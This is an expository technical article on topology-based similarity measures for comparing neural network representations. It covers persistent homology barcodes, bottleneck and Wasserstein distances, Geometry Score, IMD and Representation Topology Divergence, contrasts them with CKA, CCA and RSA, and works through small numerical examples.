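# Topology-based similarity measures for comparing neural network representations

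## What is being compared, and what can topology add?

Topology-based similarity measures compare neural networks by the shape that a set of inputs takes inside them. They are a type of representational similarity measure. Researchers use such measures to ask whether two networks trained from different random starting points have learned the same thing, which layer of a small network corresponds to which layer of a large one, or how much a layer still changes late in training. The best-known measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), score the linear or kernel structure that two networks share. Topological measures instead record how the inputs join into clusters and loops as a distance threshold grows.

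When a network processes n inputs, say a thousand photographs, each layer turns every photograph into a list of numbers, one per neuron. The lists from one layer form the rows of a matrix, the *representation* of the photographs at that layer. Read as positions in space, the same rows form a *point cloud*. A second network gives another matrix for the same photographs, and so does a different layer of the first network, or the same layer at an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). The rows of the two matrices correspond, since row 17 in both comes from photograph 17, but the columns don't. One layer may have 512 neurons and the other 2,048, and even when the widths match, neuron 5 in one network has no special relation to neuron 5 in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity measure as a function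 that takes two such matrices and returns a number.

There is no known true value to check a similarity score against. Outputs are easier to compare, because the share of photographs that two classifiers label differently has an obvious meaning. Activations have no such fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. The reverse does not hold, since two models can behave alike with quite different representations. Behaviour can therefore serve as a partial check on a similarity measure.

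### What counts as the same

Suppose the second network has exactly the same activations as the first, but with the neurons in a different order. Almost everyone would call this the same representation. Rotating the whole cloud of activations preserves every distance and angle between points, and most people would still call the representation the same. People disagree about whether stretching the cloud tenfold along one axis changes the representation, and the standard measures also differ in whether they count it as a change.

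A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation does not change the score. The measure therefore cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by that transformation. The choice of invariances determines which representations count as the same, and much of the disagreement between measures arises from differences in this choice.

Of the standard measures, CCA ignores the widest range of transformations. Given two representations X and Y, with the mean of each column subtracted, CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y whose values over the n inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has neurons. The usual score is the mean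 of these correlations. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to the activations (any stretching, shearing or rotation that can be undone) leaves the score unchanged.

SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA designed to be less sensitive to noise. SVCCA drops the directions in which the activations hardly vary, usually keeping enough principal components to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest. PWCCA keeps all the directions but takes a weighted mean of the correlations, giving a correlation more weight if the matching weighted sum accounts for more of the original activations. Both variants lose some of CCA's invariance. A linear map can change which directions SVCCA keeps, and even a rotation can change PWCCA's weights because they are computed neuron by neuron.

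When they introduced SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues argued for invariance to every invertible linear map on the grounds that the next layer of the network can absorb such a map. If A transforms the activations and the next layer's weights W become A⁻¹W, the product is unchanged, and so is everything downstream. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give two arguments against this invariance in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

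A theorem limits similarity measures that are invariant to every invertible linear transformation. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, with the same number of neurons (at least n) and each of rank n. The rows of each matrix are then linearly independent, so some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y. An invariant measure must give X and XA the same score against any third representation, so it gives all such representations the same score. This can arise in practice because some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are examples in the whole training set.

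The other argument is that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so stretching a network's activations would change how it trains afterwards, even if it still computes the same function. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to agree in their large directions of variation, which suggests that these directions don't just reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalization, a common training step that rescales activations, is an invertible linear map that changes how the network behaves.

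The theorem settles the question for wide layers and few inputs. It does not apply when inputs far outnumber neurons, and whether to discard scale then depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know what a linear readout could extract from a layer has reason to discard it, but someone who cares which inputs lie close together, as in image retrieval, does not.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as the measure that keeps scale. In its linear form it is

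CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Each entry of YᵀX is, up to a constant, the covariance of one neuron in Y with one neuron in X, so the numerator adds up all the squared covariances between the two layers, and the denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. The same numerator has a second reading. It equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs i and j, of the dot product of i and j in the first representation times their dot product in the second. CKA thus asks whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are similar in the other. It needs the same inputs in the same order, but the layers can differ in width. One can also replace the dot product with another kernel, for instance one that decays with distance; Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their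 experiments.

Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a representation leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction changes it. Suppose one layer places four inputs at the corners of a square with side 1, centred on the origin, and a second layer places them at the corners of the same square stretched to twice its width. Then XᵀX has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 1, and YᵀX has 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. The numerator of CKA is 2² + 1² = 5 and the denominator is √2 · √17 ≈ 5.83, so CKA is about 0.86, while CCA is 1.

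Two more measures complete the standard set. *Orthogonal Procrustes* rotates one cloud to match the other as closely as possible and reports the remaining distance, so 0 means a perfect match. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists all the pairwise distances within each representation and correlates the two lists. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that rotation and uniform scaling do not affect RSA, because rotation preserves the distances and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which does not affect a rank correlation. This holds for Euclidean distances. RSA as first proposed used Pearson correlations between activation vectors, which a rotation can change, so RSA's invariances depend on how distance is measured.

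| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | can change | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, without preprocessing | unchanged | can change | can change | can change |
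| RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

Below, "alignment-based similarity" stands for CKA, CCA and its variants, and Procrustes together. (CKA also has faults that have nothing to do with invariance, such as a bias when inputs are few.)

### From a cloud of points to a barcode

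Linear CKA adds up one product for every pair of inputs, near or far, into a single sum in which the large directions of variation weigh most. Two point clouds could have the same broad layout but differ in how their points group at close range, and the sum would reflect little of that difference. Persistent homology instead examines the points at one scale after another.

To build the *Vietoris-Rips complex* of a set of points at threshold t, we draw an edge between every two points that lie at most t apart. We then fill in the triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, the solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger groups. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) gives the definition that a group of points belongs to the complex exactly when no two of its members are further apart than t.

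Homology counts the holes in such an object by dimension. H0 counts connected pieces, or clusters. H1 counts independent loops, where a loop is a closed path of edges that is not filled in by triangles. H2 counts enclosed voids, like the inside of a hollow ball. Higher degrees can also be calculated, but they require increasing amounts of computation.

At t = 0 every point is its own cluster. As t grows, edges and triangles appear and never disappear, so clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. Persistent homology records the threshold at which each cluster or loop appears (its birth) and the one at which it merges or fills in (its death). These intervals make up the *barcode*, with one bar per cluster or loop. A long bar represents a feature that persists over a wide range of distances, while a short one may only be an artifact of sampling.

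The square with side 1 shows the whole procedure. Call its corners a, b, c and d, in order around the edge.

- From t = 0 up to 1 there are four separate points and so four clusters.
- At t = 1 all four sides appear at once. Three of them are enough to connect the corners, so three clusters die. The fourth side connects nothing new; it closes the ring, and a loop appears.
- At t = √2, about 1.41, the two diagonals appear, and with them all the triangles. The triangles abc and acd together cover the square, and the loop dies.

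The H0 barcode therefore has three bars from 0 to 1 and one that never ends, since one cluster always remains. The H1 barcode has a single bar from 1 to √2. It ends at √2 because the loop is then the border of a set of triangles and no longer counts. We can check this with algebra. The border of triangle abc consists of ab, bc and ac, and that of acd consists of ac, cd and da. When we add the two borders, ac cancels because it occurs twice, which leaves ab, bc, cd and da, the edges of the loop.

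The Vietoris-Rips rule is a shortcut for a more faithful construction, the Čech complex, which grows a ball around each point and fills in a triangle only when its three balls share a common point. For three points at distance 1 from one another, the Čech complex has a loop between t = 1 and about t = 1.15, where t is the diameter of the balls. The Vietoris-Rips complex has no loop there because it fills in the triangle as soon as its edges appear. The two complexes always give the same clusters. Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that the Vietoris-Rips complex is preferred because it is easier to compute for point clouds in many dimensions. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

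Methods that don't use topology can also separate scales. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) turns the similarity matrix inside CKA into a random walk over the inputs and varies the number of steps, which gives a version of CKA at each of several scales. The paper notes that this approach is related to topological measures. A barcode also records individual events, such as two groups of inputs merging at a particular distance.

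### Clusters merge along the minimum spanning tree

For clusters, homology reduces to a much older and simpler idea, the minimum spanning tree. A *spanning tree* of n points is a set of n − 1 edges that connects them all, and a *minimum spanning tree* is one with the smallest total length. Its edge lengths are the lengths of the finite H0 bars.

This follows from how Kruskal's algorithm builds such a tree. The algorithm sorts all pairs of points by distance and goes through them from the shortest up. If the two points are in different clusters, it keeps the edge and merges the clusters. If they are already in the same cluster, it skips the edge, which would only close a loop. Raising the threshold t adds the edges in the same order, and a cluster dies exactly when an edge connects two clusters that were separate until then, which is also when the algorithm keeps an edge. *What Converges in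 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proves the correspondence along these lines.

Proving that Kruskal's tree is the shortest takes one more step, which *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) includes in its own proof. For any split of the points into two groups, a tree that leaves out the shortest edge between the groups can be made shorter. Adding that edge creates a ring, which must cross between the groups a second time, over a longer edge. Removing the longer edge leaves a shorter tree that still connects all the points. So a minimum tree must include the shortest edge across every split, and those are the edges that Kruskal's algorithm keeps.

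When distances are tied, there can be more than one minimum spanning tree. In the square, any three of the four sides form one. These trees all have the same edge lengths, so the barcode is well defined, but a method that uses the identity of the edges needs a rule for breaking ties. Some authors, including Beers and colleagues, index the complex by the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points, which makes their bars half as long. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) points out that the H0 death times are the heights at which single-linkage clustering merges clusters.

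The correspondence makes H0 easy to compute, because computing a spanning tree is routine. It also shows how little information H0 contains, since the barcode of 100 points keeps only 99 of their 4,950 pairwise distances. Ten points spaced one unit apart have the same H0 barcode (nine bars of length 1 and one infinite bar) whether they lie along a straight line or around a ring, so telling the two arrangements apart requires H1.

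### Topology that depends on distances

Topological similarity measures do not ignore every continuous deformation of the cloud, although topology is often introduced as the study of what survives bending and stretching. A measure that ignored them all would be useless, because a finite set of points has no shape by itself. It is n separate dots, and any set of n dots can be continuously matched with any other. Every pair of representations would therefore count as identical. CCA has a milder form of this problem on wide layers.

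A barcode is computed entirely from the distances that determine when each edge appears, so the endpoint of every bar is the distance between some two points in the cloud. Stretching the square to twice its width changes the barcode. Two clusters die at 1, a third survives until 2, and the loop now lasts from 2 to √5, about 2.24. CCA gave the original and stretched squares a perfect similarity score, so in that sense it is less sensitive to geometry than the barcode is.

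Klabunde and colleagues accordingly list the same invariances for the three topology-based measures in their survey as for CKA. These measures are invariant to rotation, uniform scaling and shifting, but not to general linear maps. (A barcode grows with the point cloud, so invariance to scaling requires dividing by a typical distance.) Topology therefore doesn't remove CKA's sensitivity to stretching along one direction. It changes how a measure uses the distances between points. CKA uses all of them at once, while H0 uses only the n − 1 distances at which components merge.

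Although H0 bars depend on distances, a little noise in the activations changes them only a little. If no distance between two points changes by more than some small amount, then no bar's length changes by more than that amount, when the bars are sorted by length before and after the change.

### One cloud at a time, or two together

Because a barcode describes only one point cloud, measuring similarity requires a way to compare two. Researchers have taken two approaches, and a second small example shows why the difference between them matters.

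For example, two networks might each represent the same four photographs, two of cats and two of trucks, as the corners of a rectangle 1 unit high and 2 units wide. In the first network, the two cats are on the left side and the two trucks are on the right. In the second, the first cat and first truck are on the left, and the second cat and second truck are on the right. For any purpose involving cats and trucks, these networks differ about as much as they can.

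The two clouds have identical barcodes because they occupy the same positions and differ only in which label is at each position. CCA also gives the maximum score of 1, because swapping the two axes and rescaling them turns one representation into the other. Linear CKA gives 8/17, or about 0.47, and RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation gives 0.5.

Measures of the first family summarise each cloud separately and then compare the summaries. Two examples are the Geometry Score, which compares how long each number of loops persists, and the Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance, which uses the spectrum of a nearest-neighbour graph. Neither changes when cats and trucks are exchanged. A *paired comparison* uses the fact that row i in both matrices comes from the same input. CKA, CCA, Procrustes and RSA are all paired. The leading paired topological measure is Representation Topology Divergence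 (RTD), which detects distance thresholds at which the two clouds connect the *same* inputs differently. In the example, this happens between distances 1 and 2, where the first network groups cat with cat and the second groups cat with truck.

You and colleagues offer some evidence that paired topological structure is worth separating from distance in real networks. They computed a minimum spanning tree for each representation and measured the share of the n − 1 edges that two trees had in common, ignoring edge lengths. On 1,024 matched images and texts, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. They then weighted each shared edge by how closely its lengths in the two trees matched. When a 10 per cent mismatch reduced an edge's weight by roughly 60 per cent, the score fell to 34.9 per cent of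 its original value. At a setting ten times as strict, it fell to 5.5 per cent. Some drop was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. The better evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened as the length requirement tightened. Larger models seem to agree increasingly on which inputs are neighbours, but much less on how far apart they are.

In the same experiment, the overlap of the trees correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs with a much simpler score, the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Counting shared neighbours would therefore have worked nearly as well as comparing trees, at least for ranking those pairs of models.

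Separate summaries discard information, but unlike paired measures, they need no correspondence between rows. They can therefore be used to compare two clouds that come from different inputs or contain different numbers of points.

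## What can be learned from comparing each cloud's barcode separately?

To compare two barcodes, we have to decide which bar in one corresponds to which bar in the other. The bars are unlabeled, and one barcode may have more bars. Each standard distance is therefore the size of the smallest change that turns one list of bars into the other.

### The cost of turning one barcode into another

Write each bar as a point (b, d), its birth and its death. A barcode drawn this way is a *persistence diagram*, and short bars lie near the diagonal where b = d. Moving a bar from (b, d) to (b′, d′) costs max(|b − b′|, |d − d′|), the larger of the two shifts. Deleting a bar costs (d − b)/2, because shrinking it to its midpoint moves each end by half its length. A matching pairs some bars of barcode D with bars of barcode D′ and deletes the rest. The *bottleneck distance* is the largest single cost in the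 best matching:

d_B(D, D′) = min over matchings of max(cost).

The *p-Wasserstein distance* adds up all the costs:

W_p(D, D′) = min over matchings of (Σ costᵖ)^(1/p).

The finite H0 bars end at 1, 1 and 1 in the unit square and at 1, 1 and 2 in its stretched copy. Lengthening one bar by 1 makes the two sets match, so d_B and W₁ both equal 1. The square's loop lasts from 1 to 1.41 and the copy's from 2 to 2.24. Moving one loop's bar onto the other would shift an endpoint by 1, but deleting the bars takes shifts of only 0.21 and 0.12. The bottleneck distance for H1 is therefore 0.21 and W₁ is 0.33. The best matching deletes both loops as if they were unrelated noise, although one is a stretched version of the other.

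The choice between the maximum and the sum matters more when there are many bars. If 999 long bars each grow by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is 0.01 and W₁ is 9.99. The bottleneck distance depends only on the largest discrepancy, while the Wasserstein distance also adds up small differences that may be noise.

Finding the best matching is slow for large diagrams. Carrière, Cuturi and Oudot avoid the search in *Sliced Wasserstein Kernel for Persistence Diagrams* (2017). Their *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects each diagram onto a line through the origin at angle θ, which turns the bar (b, d) into the single number b cos θ + d sin θ. To make the two lists equally long, each diagram also receives the projected midpoints of the other diagram's bars. On a line the best matching simply pairs the numbers in sorted order, so the cost at angle θ is the sum of the gaps between the two sorted lists.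 Averaging over all angles gives

SW(D, D′) = (1/2π) ∫ W₁(D_θ + M′_θ, D′_θ + M_θ) dθ,

where D_θ holds the projected bars of D, M_θ holds their projected midpoints, and the primed symbols do the same for D′. The shortcut loses little. *Topological Clustering via Sliced Wasserstien Kernels* (2026) cites a proof that, for diagrams with a bounded number of points, SW and the ordinary diagram distance W₁ bound each other up to constants.

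### What the stability theorem promises

A little noise in the activations changes the H0 bars only a little. The stability theorem, which *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (2012) proves for a wide class of spaces, extends this guarantee to loops and voids, with the bottleneck distance as the measure of change. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) writes the bound for the Vietoris-Rips complex as

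d_B(D(P), D(P′)) ≤ 2 d_GH(P, P′),

where D(P) is the barcode of the point cloud P and d_GH is the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. To compute d_GH, we link every point of one cloud to at least one point of the other. The distortion of such a linking is the largest difference between the distance of two points in P and the distance of their partners in P′. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion that any linking achieves. The halves cancel, so the theorem amounts to this: if we can link two clouds so that no distance differs by more than ε, then their barcodes differ by at most ε in bottleneck distance.

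So if noise moves every activation vector by at most 0.01, distances change by at most 0.02, and so does the barcode. The clouds may have different numbers of points. The guarantee works in one direction only, since very different clouds can have the same barcode.

The guarantee is weaker for Wasserstein distances. A single vector can be an endpoint of the edges that create or fill in many loops, so moving it can shift many bars. The Wasserstein distance adds up all those shifts. Skraba and Turner bound the total in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams* (2020) by counting how many births and deaths can depend on one point. According to *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets* (2022), their result holds for Euclidean clouds with a limit on the number of points, and nobody had yet proved a similar result for general finite metric spaces.

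### Four inputs on a line

The stability theorem lets us link photograph 17 in one network to photograph 802 in the other if that makes the distances agree better. This freedom to link different photographs is the main weakness of comparing barcodes, and it explains why exchanging cats and trucks left them unchanged.

Suppose a layer with a single neuron gives the inputs a, b, c and d the activations 0, 1, 5 and 6 in one network and 0, 5, 1 and 6 in another. The first network groups a with b and c with d, while the second groups a with c and b with d. Both clouds have points at 0, 1, 5 and 6, so their barcodes are identical. Two clusters die at threshold 1, a third dies at 4, one survives forever, and there are no loops. The bottleneck, Wasserstein and sliced Wasserstein distances are therefore all 0. If we link each input to itself, the distortion is 4, because a and b are 1 apart in one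 network and 5 apart in the other. The theorem also allows us to link points by position, which reduces the distortion to 0.

Linear CKA detects the change. Subtracting the mean leaves (−3, −2, 2, 3) and (−3, 2, −2, 3). Their dot product is 10 and each has a squared length of 26, so CKA is 10²/26² ≈ 0.15. RSA with rank correlation gives about −0.09. CCA did not detect the regrouping of cats and trucks, but it falls to 0.38 here because with a single neuron there is no second axis to swap.

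A barcode distance of 0 therefore doesn't show that two networks treat their inputs alike. A large distance is more informative because, by the stability theorem, it proves that no way of matching points between the two clouds, including the true matching, preserves the distances between points.

Barcodes still have the advantage that they need no shared inputs. However, the ability to compare different numbers of inputs is less useful than it seems, because the distance between barcodes also depends on sample size. For example, 11 evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1 give ten finite bars of length 0.1, while 101 evenly spaced points on the same segment give a hundred of length 0.01. The optimal matching deletes every bar, which gives a bottleneck distance of 0.05 and a W₁ of 1 between two samples of the same shape. Using equal sample sizes removes most of this problem.

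### Shorter summaries: loop counts and heat

Some measures reduce each cloud to something simpler than a full barcode. *Geometry Score* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2018) evaluates generative adversarial networks, which produce synthetic images, by whether the synthetic images form a cloud of the same shape as the real ones. The score counts only loops. For each number i, it records the fraction of the threshold range over which the cloud has exactly i loops, called the relative living time.

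On a large dataset the Vietoris-Rips complex has too many triangles, so the method picks 64 points at random as *landmarks* and builds a *witness complex* on them. A group of landmarks enters the complex if some data point, the witness, has those landmarks as its nearest ones, give or take a tolerance α that plays the part of the threshold. The default settings repeat this for 10,000 random choices of landmarks and average the living times. The score is then

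GeomScore(X, Y) = Σᵢ (MRLT(i, X) − MRLT(i, Y))²,

where MRLT(i, X) is the mean relative living time of i loops in X. The living times of one cloud add up to 1, so the score compares two probability distributions over the number of loops.

We can calculate this for the two rectangles using the Vietoris-Rips complex without landmarks, ending the range when the loop fills in. The square has no loop for 71 per cent of the range and one loop for 29 per cent. The stretched copy has no loop for 89 per cent and one loop for 11 per cent. The squared differences between these shares add up to about 0.07.

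Khrulkov and Oseledets tested the method on five flat shapes of 5,000 points each, and it found the right number of loops in all of them. On photographs of faces, it distinguished a good generator from a deliberately weakened one, whose images formed a cloud with hardly any loops. These results concern datasets and generators, not layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets warn that the score misses changes such as adding a constant to every image, and advise using datasets of equal size.

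Two later papers disagree about whether the score covers several scales. *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets* (2022) says it captures multi-scale differences, whereas *The Shape of Data* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2019) describes it as purely global. The barcode covers all scales, but the living times record only how long each number of loops lasted. A small loop that exists early and a large one that exists late count the same if they last equally long, so most of the information about scale is lost.

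According to both papers, the score is slow to compute. Khrulkov and Oseledets report about 0.9 seconds on a laptop for one choice of landmarks on the images of one handwritten digit, which comes to two and a half hours for the default 10,000 choices.

Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed the Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance (IMD) as a faster alternative. It often appears in lists of topological measures, but it doesn't use barcodes at all. It joins two points by an edge if either is among the other's five nearest neighbours, and then follows how heat would spread through the resulting graph. If A is the matrix of edges and D the diagonal matrix of the number of edges at each point, the normalised Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). From its eigenvalues λᵢ, IMD computes the *heat trace*

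h(t) = Σᵢ e^(−λᵢt).

If one unit of heat is placed on a single point, some of it is still there at time t. The heat trace h(t) is the sum of this remaining amount over all starting points. It equals the number of points at t = 0 and falls towards the number of separate pieces in the graph as t grows. With one nearest neighbour instead of five, the four inputs on a line form two separate edges, and their heat trace is 2 + 2e^(−2t), which falls from 4 to 2. The trace is the same for both networks because this measure too depends only on which positions are occupied.

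The distance between two clouds is the largest weighted gap between their heat traces:

IMD(X, Y) = max over t of e^(−2(t + 1/t)) · |h_X(t) − h_Y(t)|.

The weight comes from a theorem that makes this quantity a lower bound on a more elaborate distance between shapes. It peaks at t = 1, which Tsitsulin and colleagues say favours differences at medium scale, and it also suppresses large scales. A gap at t = 5 counts about 600 times less than an equal gap at t = 1. In a graph of thousands of points, however, the number of clusters shows at large t, so most of the heat trace's information about clusters is lost in the final IMD score.

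IMD is fast because it estimates the trace from 100 random vectors instead of computing all the eigenvalues. In tests by Tsitsulin and colleagues, the error was about 0.001. The running time grows almost linearly with the number of points if the neighbour search is approximate. IMD also doesn't need shared inputs, so the team could use it to compare word vectors trained on Wikipedia in 16 languages without a dictionary to link the vocabularies. Related languages, such as the Slavic ones, came out close together.

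They also followed the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, during training. As measured by IMD, the layer moved closer to its own final state and to the final layer of ResNet-20, a different architecture with roughly a fiftieth of the parameters. They conclude that the networks "share similar final structures". This is true of the overall shape, since both networks learned to sort images into the same number of classes and so should end with a similar number of clusters. But IMD would show the same agreement if the networks had put different images in those clusters.

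### Barcode distances on real activations

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) applied the sliced Wasserstein distance to the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A convolutional layer produces one activation vector for each location in an image. To limit computation, they kept only the longest vector for each of 1,000 test images, so each layer became a cloud of 1,000 points.

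Within one network, the distances between layers formed a grid-like pattern similar to the one that Kornblith and colleagues had found with CKA and attributed to skip connections. Purvine and colleagues then trained 100 copies of the network from different random initial weights. For a layer in one copy, they correlated its distances to all the layers of that copy with its distances to the layers of another copy. The average correlation was about 0.91, so a layer's position relative to the others hardly depended on the initial weights.

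The sliced Wasserstein distance did worse on a sensitivity test that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt designed in 2021. The test counts how many principal components can be deleted from a layer before the measured change exceeds the normal difference between two networks trained from different random starts. A good measure should detect the change before the layer has lost much of its content. The sliced Wasserstein distance's sensitivity depended heavily on the layer's depth, and Purvine and colleagues concluded that it fails the test, as CKA does. They suspect that keeping one vector per image is part of the reason.

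The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that depth reproducibly affects the shape of the cloud. It is weaker evidence about what the networks learned, since swapping which image sits at which point would leave every barcode unchanged. Scale may also contribute to the correlation, since without rescaling, two layers can be far apart merely because one has larger activations. All 100 networks also had the same architecture. Purvine and colleagues looked at others, including AlexNet and two versions of Inception, but compared them only by eye, using graphs that summarise how clusters overlap.

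Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, bring barcodes into neuroscience as a supplement to RSA. They sampled 1,000 points from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and flattened them onto a ring. The torus has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, and flattening removed the second. The distances before and after flattening still had a rank correlation of 0.986. Because flattening left the order of the distances almost intact, a researcher who relied on RSA would not learn that a loop had disappeared.

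Brown and Farivar also used real data from a well-known 2008 comparison, which had used RSA and found that humans and monkeys represent objects similarly in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain. The data were two matrices of distances between the responses to 92 images, one averaged over four people in a brain scanner and one over two monkeys with implanted electrodes. They drew 100 random resamples of the images, used the same resamples for both species, and computed a barcode for each resample in each species. They then added up the bottleneck distances between barcodes within each species and compared the total with 1,000 totals obtained by randomly swapping barcodes between the species. The difference between the species was significant for both clusters and loops (p < 0.001 for each).

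They read this as a real difference between the species that RSA had missed. But all 100 barcodes for a species come from a single matrix, so they aren't independent observations, and with enough resamples almost any fixed difference between two matrices becomes significant. The test is also sensitive to the size of the distances, which rank correlation ignores. Brain scans and electrodes have different noise, and noise alone can make all the distances in one matrix larger. The result shows that the matrices differ in shape or scale, but not that the difference comes from how the two species see objects.

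The same study compared the human data with six layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in its only analysis of an artificial network. Here RSA and the barcodes led to the same conclusion. No layer correlated significantly with the human matrix, and every layer differed from it in both clusters and loops. Only four of the six layers had any loops.

### Recovering which inputs belong together

Brown and Farivar's procedure has a further step that partly takes labels into account. To rank several models against a target, they measure the bottleneck distance between each model's barcode and the target's for the *same* resample of inputs. Suppose a resample of the four inputs on a line contains only a and b. They are 1 apart in the first network and 5 apart in the second, so the finite bars have lengths 1 and 5, and the bottleneck distance is 2.5, which comes from deleting the longer bar. The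 barcodes of these matching subsets differ even though the full barcodes are identical. This works only when the networks share inputs, so it gives up the main advantage of separate summaries.

*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) uses shared inputs more directly. It draws a *mapper graph* of each representation, where nodes are clusters of inputs and edges join clusters that overlap. It then links clusters across the two graphs if they share inputs. Each link's weight is the number of shared inputs divided by the number of inputs in at least one of the two clusters. For the four inputs on a line, the clusters are {a, b} and {c, d} in one network and {a, c} and {b, d} in the other. Each cluster shares one input out of three with each cluster in the other network, so all four links have weight 1/3. If both networks had formed the same clusters, there would be only two links,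 each with weight 1.

TopoAlign is a tool for visual inspection and gives no single similarity score. Yan and colleagues used it to compare the final layer of BERT-base, a language model, after two rounds of fine-tuning with the same layer after six. With the default settings, TopoAlign found 78 pairs of matching regions and split one component of the earlier graph into seven parts. Giving more weight to the edges of the earlier graph merged the seven parts into one. The graphs show which words moved together, but the number of matching regions depends on the user's settings.

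## How does Representation Topology Divergence work?

TopoAlign shows which clusters two networks share, but users must judge the overall similarity by eye. *Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) also uses the identity of the inputs, but calculates a single score. Its method, Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), pools the neighbour relations of two networks and measures how much each network's clusters and loops differ from the pooled ones.

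### Pooling the neighbours of two networks

Let w be the matrix of distances between n inputs in the first representation, and w′ the matrix of distances between the same inputs in the second. Both matrices are n × n, however many neurons the two layers have, and the entries w_ab and w′_ab refer to the same two inputs. RTD uses only these matrices, so it never measures the distance from a point in one representation to a point in the other. *Manifold Topology Divergence*, by Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, presents a measure of the same name that does use such distances, designed for point clouds that lie in one shared space, such as real and generated images.

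At a threshold t, the first network has a neighbour graph that joins inputs a and b if w_ab ≤ t. The second network has its own graph on the same inputs. In general, we can't follow each cluster of the first graph into the second, because neither graph contains the other. For example, some pairs of photographs may be neighbours only in the first network and others only in the second.

RTD therefore compares each graph with a third one that contains the edges of both. This third graph is built from the matrix min(w, w′), which holds the smaller of the two distances for every pair of inputs. It joins a and b at threshold t exactly when at least one of the networks places them within t of each other. Below, "the union" means this graph with its triangles and larger groups filled in by the Vietoris-Rips rule. The union can contain more triangles than the two separate complexes together, because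 it also fills in triangles whose three edges are not all present in either network's graph alone.

The union contains the first network's complex. Each cluster of w therefore lies inside exactly one cluster of the union, and each loop of w is also a closed path there, though triangles may have filled it in. The same holds for w′.

### What a bar means

Two clusters that are separate in w may already have merged in the union. The edges that connect them then come from w′, since w has no edge between the two clusters. The union may also have a loop that w lacks, for instance a ring of four inputs in which two edges come from each network. RTD counts both kinds of discrepancy at every threshold. Let k_w(t) be the number of clusters in w at threshold t, k_u(t) the number in the union, and ℓ(t) the number of independent loops in the union that don't correspond to any loop in w. Then

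RTD(w, w′) = ∫ [ k_w(t) − k_u(t) + ℓ(t) ] dt,

where the integral runs over all thresholds from 0 up. The quantity in brackets is the number of discrepancies at threshold t. RTD(w, w′) thus measures what w lacks compared with the union, and RTD(w′, w) measures what w′ lacks.

The discrepancies form their own barcode, which Barannikov and colleagues call the R-Cross-Barcode (*cross-barcode* for short). A bar starts at the threshold where a discrepancy appears and ends where it disappears. A cluster bar ends when w merges the two clusters too. A loop bar ends either when w forms the same loop or when triangles fill in the loop in the union. RTD is the sum of the lengths of the bars, so discrepancies that persist over a wider range of distances count for more.

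Barannikov and colleagues obtain the cross-barcode as the degree-1 barcode of an auxiliary complex Ĝ, built from w and min(w, w′). At every threshold, an *exact sequence* connects its homology to that of w and the union:

H1(w) → H1(union) → H1(Ĝ) → H0(w) → H0(union).

Each arrow is a linear map between vector spaces. The first takes a loop in w to the same loop in the union, and the last takes a cluster of w to the cluster of the union that contains it. "Exact" means that the outputs of each arrow are precisely the elements that the next arrow sends to zero.

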